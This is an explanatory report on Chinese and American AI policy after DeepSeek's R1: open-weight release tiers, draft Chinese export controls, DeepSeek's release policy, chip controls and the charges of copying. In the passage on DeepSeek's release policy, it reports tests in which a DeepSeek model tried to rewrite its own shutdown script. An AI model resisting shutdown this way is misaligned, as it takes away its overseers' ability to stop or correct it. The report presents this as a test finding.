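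3. Developers would in principle not release core technology that affects national security, or would release it only within a strictly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that no one may publish, including those whose weights could help make components of chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. The second criterion could be very broad, because models that are good at programming are often also good at finding flaws in software.

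A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models changes little, because few people have enough compute to use them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models. The engineer's employer benefits from open release, but the hardware argument is sound. Webster makes a similar one, noting that running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. He therefore doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown on open models, especially as China already monitors its internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. The engineer's argument is also weakest for cyberattacks, because a criminal group may need to rent only enough chips to run a few copies of a model.

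By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the general public. In August, Cheung and Wang concluded that Beijing was converging on a tiered approach. Their evidence was mostly scholarship and state media, but two months later the government published a draft along similar lines.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 of them are AI technologies, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would go on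 the banned list and 26 on the restricted list. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as well as agents built for national defence or critical infrastructure. The restricted list matters more for commercial developers. According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), the list could include any model with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The ministries named no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. R1 was about a third of that size.

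The ministries also proposed two large exceptions, the first for API access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use the model through an API. A company could therefore sell foreigners access to a model of any size if it kept the weights on its own servers. This would give companies a new reason to keep the largest models closed.

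The second exception is for AI technology that has "already entered the public domain" through open source or academic papers. It clearly covers models that are already available, but it is much less certain that it covers the first release of new weights. Read literally, it does not, because weights are not public until the developer uploads them, so the developer of a very large model would need permission to publish it. On a looser reading, publishing a model places it in the public domain, so no permission is necessary. It would be odd, though, if a company needed a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer but not to give them to everyone. Neither the ministries' public explanations nor the press coverage settles the question.

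Observers did not expect an end to open release. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, called the controls "not the end of open weight" in the October issue of its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop models from going abroad, though it is not doing so now.

The public could comment until 15 November, and the catalogue appears to have still been a draft in early December. However, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that one part, a requirement that companies register some transfers in advance, took effect on 16 October.

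The draft supports much of what Webster wrote in August and much of what Cheung and Wang wrote that month. Xinhua describes the draft as a "tiered and categorized management approach". The government seems committed to the open release of ordinary models, which the draft largely leaves alone. It has made no such commitment for the largest models. Until the government explains how the rules apply to new weights, Webster's view that the balance is undecided remains the safer one.

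### DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its own rules for deciding which models to release. The 12-page document summarises an internal policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights. The company says it wants to manage the risks of open release while keeping the benefits, and does not regard openness itself as the risk, according to the Beijing News article *DeepSeek Sets a “Threshold” for Open Source* (Zhao, 2026).

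The main change is that DeepSeek will approve open release separately from its web and API services, so a model that passes for one may not pass for the other. DeepSeek can add guardrails on its own servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but downloaded weights do not include them. It will therefore run tests without guardrails on every model it plans to publish. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails, against 12 percent with them.

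DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model already available and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for each of the four risks, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good at cyberattacks, for example.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
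| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Proof, recorded internally, that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

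A red line here is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company will not go ahead with a release if it judges that the risk crosses a red line.

Comparing a model with existing ones makes sense because withholding it protects almost nobody if a stronger one is already free to download. But the comparison also means that another company's careless release could loosen DeepSeek's standards. When any company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can move some of its own from L2 to L1, where they no longer need the committee's approval.

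The tiers resemble Chen Bing's proposal, except that DeepSeek, not the state, would apply them. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Liu (2026), in the Yicai article *DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, questions whether AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek does require the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them. But the ethics committee consists of at least seven people from the company's own departments and invites outside experts only when it sees a need.

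## How the release changed Chinese and American views of the AI race

The strictest tier of DeepSeek's release policy covers models that match the leading closed ones, most of which are American. Before January 2025, neither the Chinese nor the American government seems to have expected a Chinese company to come close to those models so soon. DeepSeek's R1 model gave China's leaders more confidence in their own industry. It also set off a dispute in the United States over whether the chip controls had failed.

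### How much AI mattered to Beijing before R1

Some Americans think R1 also made the Chinese government take AI seriously. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* that AI was "likely a fringe issue" in Beijing until the DeepSeek moment. But Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment say China's top leaders began following AI closely in 2017.

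The evidence supports Singer and Sheehan. The Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials, held a study session on AI in October 2018, and regulators had written several sets of AI rules before R1. Lambert himself notes that the government first proposed the AI+ initiative in March 2024, ten months before R1.

Lambert is more convincing about open models. He thinks the government adopted a strategy that companies had probably chosen on their own. R1 therefore seems to have changed what China's leaders thought their companies could achieve more than it changed how much they cared about AI.

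A few anecdotes suggest that Chinese engineers were confident too. Lambert quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who found on a trip to China that spirits were high and that export controls "only fuel their patriotic drive". But one researcher told her that a job at a top American lab was still the most desirable option.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. It holds study sessions about every six weeks, each on a single policy issue, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi Jinping. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the state media summary.

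Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap". He also admitted to shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies, in a sentence that appears in the newsletter Sinocism's translation but not in CSET's. He called for self-reliance, saying China should concentrate its resources on advanced chips and basic software so that it could build AI systems under its own control from the hardware up. He promised support through tax policy, government purchasing and AI education at every level of schooling.

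Xi also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, called the session bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. He thought China and the United States had passed the point of no return in building separate AI systems, even if Washington relaxed its export controls. Ten days earlier the United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.

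The official summary does not mention DeepSeek. R1 probably helped put AI back on the Politburo's agenda after six and a half years, but Xi's emphasis on chips is easier to explain by the American export controls. If the leadership had believed that R1 made advanced chips unnecessary, it would not have put them at the centre of its plans.

### Whether confidence led to tighter control

Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which technological confidence leads to tighter control, so R1 should have brought stricter rules. But China's economy was weak, and such rules could damage one of its few promising industries. Singer and Sheehan do not predict whether the rules will tighten.

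They see early signs of tightening in the supervision of DeepSeek's staff and in a plan for digital identity checks that would give the state more data about users and companies less. They also cite new rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, which they treat as the signature policy of the period after R1.

The labelling rules are poor evidence, because officials had drafted them before R1:

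- **August 2023:** A national standards committee proposed visible labels, as Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) describes. It even set a minimum text height of 20 pixels.
- **September 2024:** The internet regulator published draft rules and gave the public a month to comment, according to China Daily's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024).
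- **March 2025:** Four agencies issued the final rules, which took effect on 1 September. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) adds that a detailed technical standard accompanied them.

R1 could have affected only the last stage. Beijing also did most of this work in years when, by Singer and Sheehan's account, it felt behind and was loosening its rules, which fits the theory poorly.

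As Chinese models approached the best American ones in 2026, officials extended travel controls to more private companies and drafted limits on exporting the largest models. These measures keep technology and skilled people from foreigners, whereas the crackdown of 2020 disciplined companies at home. Confidence may have contributed to the new measures, but so may a wish to answer American restrictions with similar ones.

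Singer and Sheehan report that venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost 50 percent in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. State-owned companies and indebted local governments led the new spending instead. The fall shows that DeepSeek's fame did not immediately bring money to other startups. It is weak evidence of R1's longer-term effect, because R1 came out three weeks into the quarter and investments take time to arrange.

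The government kept promoting AI+ and open models while tightening other controls. This is consistent with both pressures affecting policy, but it is weak evidence, because two opposing pressures could explain almost any mix of policies.

### The American reaction and the charge of copying

On 27 January 2025, the day chip shares fell, President Donald Trump told House Republicans that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries". According to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*, he added that it could be positive, since companies might no longer have to spend billions. Days earlier he had announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, thought DeepSeek had surprised the administration.

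The House Select Committee on China (2025) saw nothing positive in it. In a report of 16 April it called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four charges:

- DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through the infrastructure of a company that the US government links to the Chinese military.
- Its answers follow party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It very probably used unlawful distillation, or training on the outputs of American models.
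- Its model appears to run on Nvidia chips that are restricted from sale to China.

Claims Journal (2025) identifies the data link as China Mobile, a state telecoms company that the United States banned from its market in 2019. It also reports that the committee relied on OpenAI's testimony for the distillation charge. OpenAI had evidence that outsiders could not see, but it was also DeepSeek's competitor.

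In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of this data.

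The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, for example, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, which is also after the period the agencies give. These models could have helped train only later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, so the charge may still be true of the original R1, but the list does not prove it. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train V3 probably included text from such models.

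### Whether R1 proved that export controls had failed

Many commentators in both countries took R1 as proof that the American chip controls had failed. Their argument has four steps:

1. The controls were supposed to stop China from building models close to the best in the world.
2. DeepSeek built one anyway.
3. It did so cheaply, with a small number of slower chips.
4. Large numbers of advanced chips are therefore unnecessary, and restricting them achieves little.

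Gregory Allen, an expert on AI policy, told a House committee that there was some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the claim that developers could do without huge numbers of advanced chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a fuller reply in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and had already lobbied for stricter controls. Amodei argues that the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems of 2026 and 2027 to need, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. He writes that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

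He also denies that V3 was surprisingly cheap. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. He also judges V3 to be worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, and equates that gap with another twofold difference in cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

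R1 was also cheap because training models to reason was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei expected this period to end quickly as developers began spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

Amodei disputes the conclusion that chips matter less, arguing that companies respond to cheaper training by building better models, not by buying fewer chips. He adds that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guesses that this was a third to a half of what a major American lab had. That number is uncertain, since NSDPI (2025), a research institute at the University of Virginia, calls the reports of such purchases unsubstantiated.

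The law had changed several times, so whether DeepSeek obtained its chips legally depends on the type of chip and the date:

| Nvidia chip | When sales to China were legal | DeepSeek's use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | Early experiments for R1 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | Training of V3 and R1 |
| H20 | Freely until April 2025, then with a licence | Reportedly part of its stock |
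| H100 | Never | Disputed |

The chips that DeepSeek says it used were probably legal. Its parent company, High-Flyer, bought its A100s before the first controls, and NSDPI reports that it acquired H800s before the United States restricted them. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed this timing for the 512 H800s used to train R1. The House committee wrote that DeepSeek used chips that "are currently restricted", which is true of the H800, but the later restriction does not make the purchase illegal.

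CTV News carried a Reuters report that American officials believed DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100 chips after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Amodei thought any H100s must have been smuggled.

R1 showed that the first export controls were badly designed, because for a year they let Nvidia sell China a chip good enough to train a model near the frontier. But R1 was not evidence that chips had stopped mattering. Besides training, DeepSeek needed them for research and to serve millions of users, and its founder had named the chip bans as the company's main problem. His remark also counts against Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies.

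### American policy after R1

On 15 April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. According to *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (Mintz, 2025), this was the first new chip restriction under Trump. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that the House committee also opened an investigation into Nvidia.

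R1 strengthened the case for restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is weak for training models but good for running them, and reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computing power to run because they write long chains of steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a ban on the chip in January.

The administration reversed the policy in July 2025, when it said it would allow H20 sales. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H800s that DeepSeek had used for R1. Buyers had to certify that the chips would not serve military purposes. In *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked for strict enforcement, even if it stopped H200 exports to China altogether. He cited documents showing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek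 extensive technical help, and said that the Chinese military now used DeepSeek's models. He also asked for tighter limits on Chinese models in the United States.

The White House endorsed open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argued that open models help startups and let organisations keep sensitive data private, and that the United States needed leading open models of its own. It left the decision to release a model to the developer. Lambert found China's AI+ plan of the same summer very similar on this point. Trump had ordered the Action Plan on 23 January 2025, before the market fall, so R1's fame did not prompt it. But the success of Chinese open models probably made its section on open weights more urgent.

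The strongest measure against DeepSeek itself came a year later, on 24 July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order became public only in October. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, notes that this was days after DeepSeek had released a new model. That model could not have caused the order, which was issued before its release.

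Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the department's reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to private companies' systems, and questions typed by American officials could reveal sensitive information. The department also said the models might contain malicious code or security flaws. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, such as for mission-critical work.

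The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Concern about Chinese servers does not justify banning these products when an American company runs the weights on its own machines. In those cases, the argument for the ban depends on the possibility of hidden flaws in the models.

China's Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington withdraw its ban on DeepSeek at once. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the ban discriminatory, said national security was a pretext for it, and threatened "all necessary measures" if it caused substantive harm. The ministry also urged both sides to use their existing dialogue on AI. Four days earlier, it had proposed limits on exports of Chinese AI, also partly on national security grounds.

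### How far behind China was in late 2026

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary widely. In early 2025 Amodei estimated that V3 performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older, while an unnamed American AI executive told the House committee that the American lead was "closer to three months" than to 18.

Two estimates from 2026 are even further apart. In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that China had 5 percent of America's compute and was two years behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so the United States had not yet achieved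 the Action Plan's aim of leading in open models.

Raschka and Liang can both be roughly right, because they measured different things. Raschka used the test scores of published models, while Liang judged the whole country's position, including its chip supply. A country with little compute can produce a few excellent models by concentrating its chips on them, but it cannot run as many experiments, train as many large models at once or serve as many users as a country with more. Distillation, where it occurs, further narrows the gap in test scores, since copying an ability takes less compute than discovering it.

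Raschka's comparison also leaves out the unreleased models that American labs use internally, which makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Liang was raising money from investors when he spoke, which gave him a reason to overstate the lead, since a shortage of compute is a good argument for more funding. Some of the difference between the two accounts may reflect real progress, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months after Liang spoke.

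Raschka's figure of three months is more useful to a company choosing a model to install. It is also evidence against Amodei's expectation that soon only the biggest spenders would be able to build good reasoning models. But if Liang's figure of 5 percent is close to correct, the United States still has far more of the chips that Amodei thought would decide the race.
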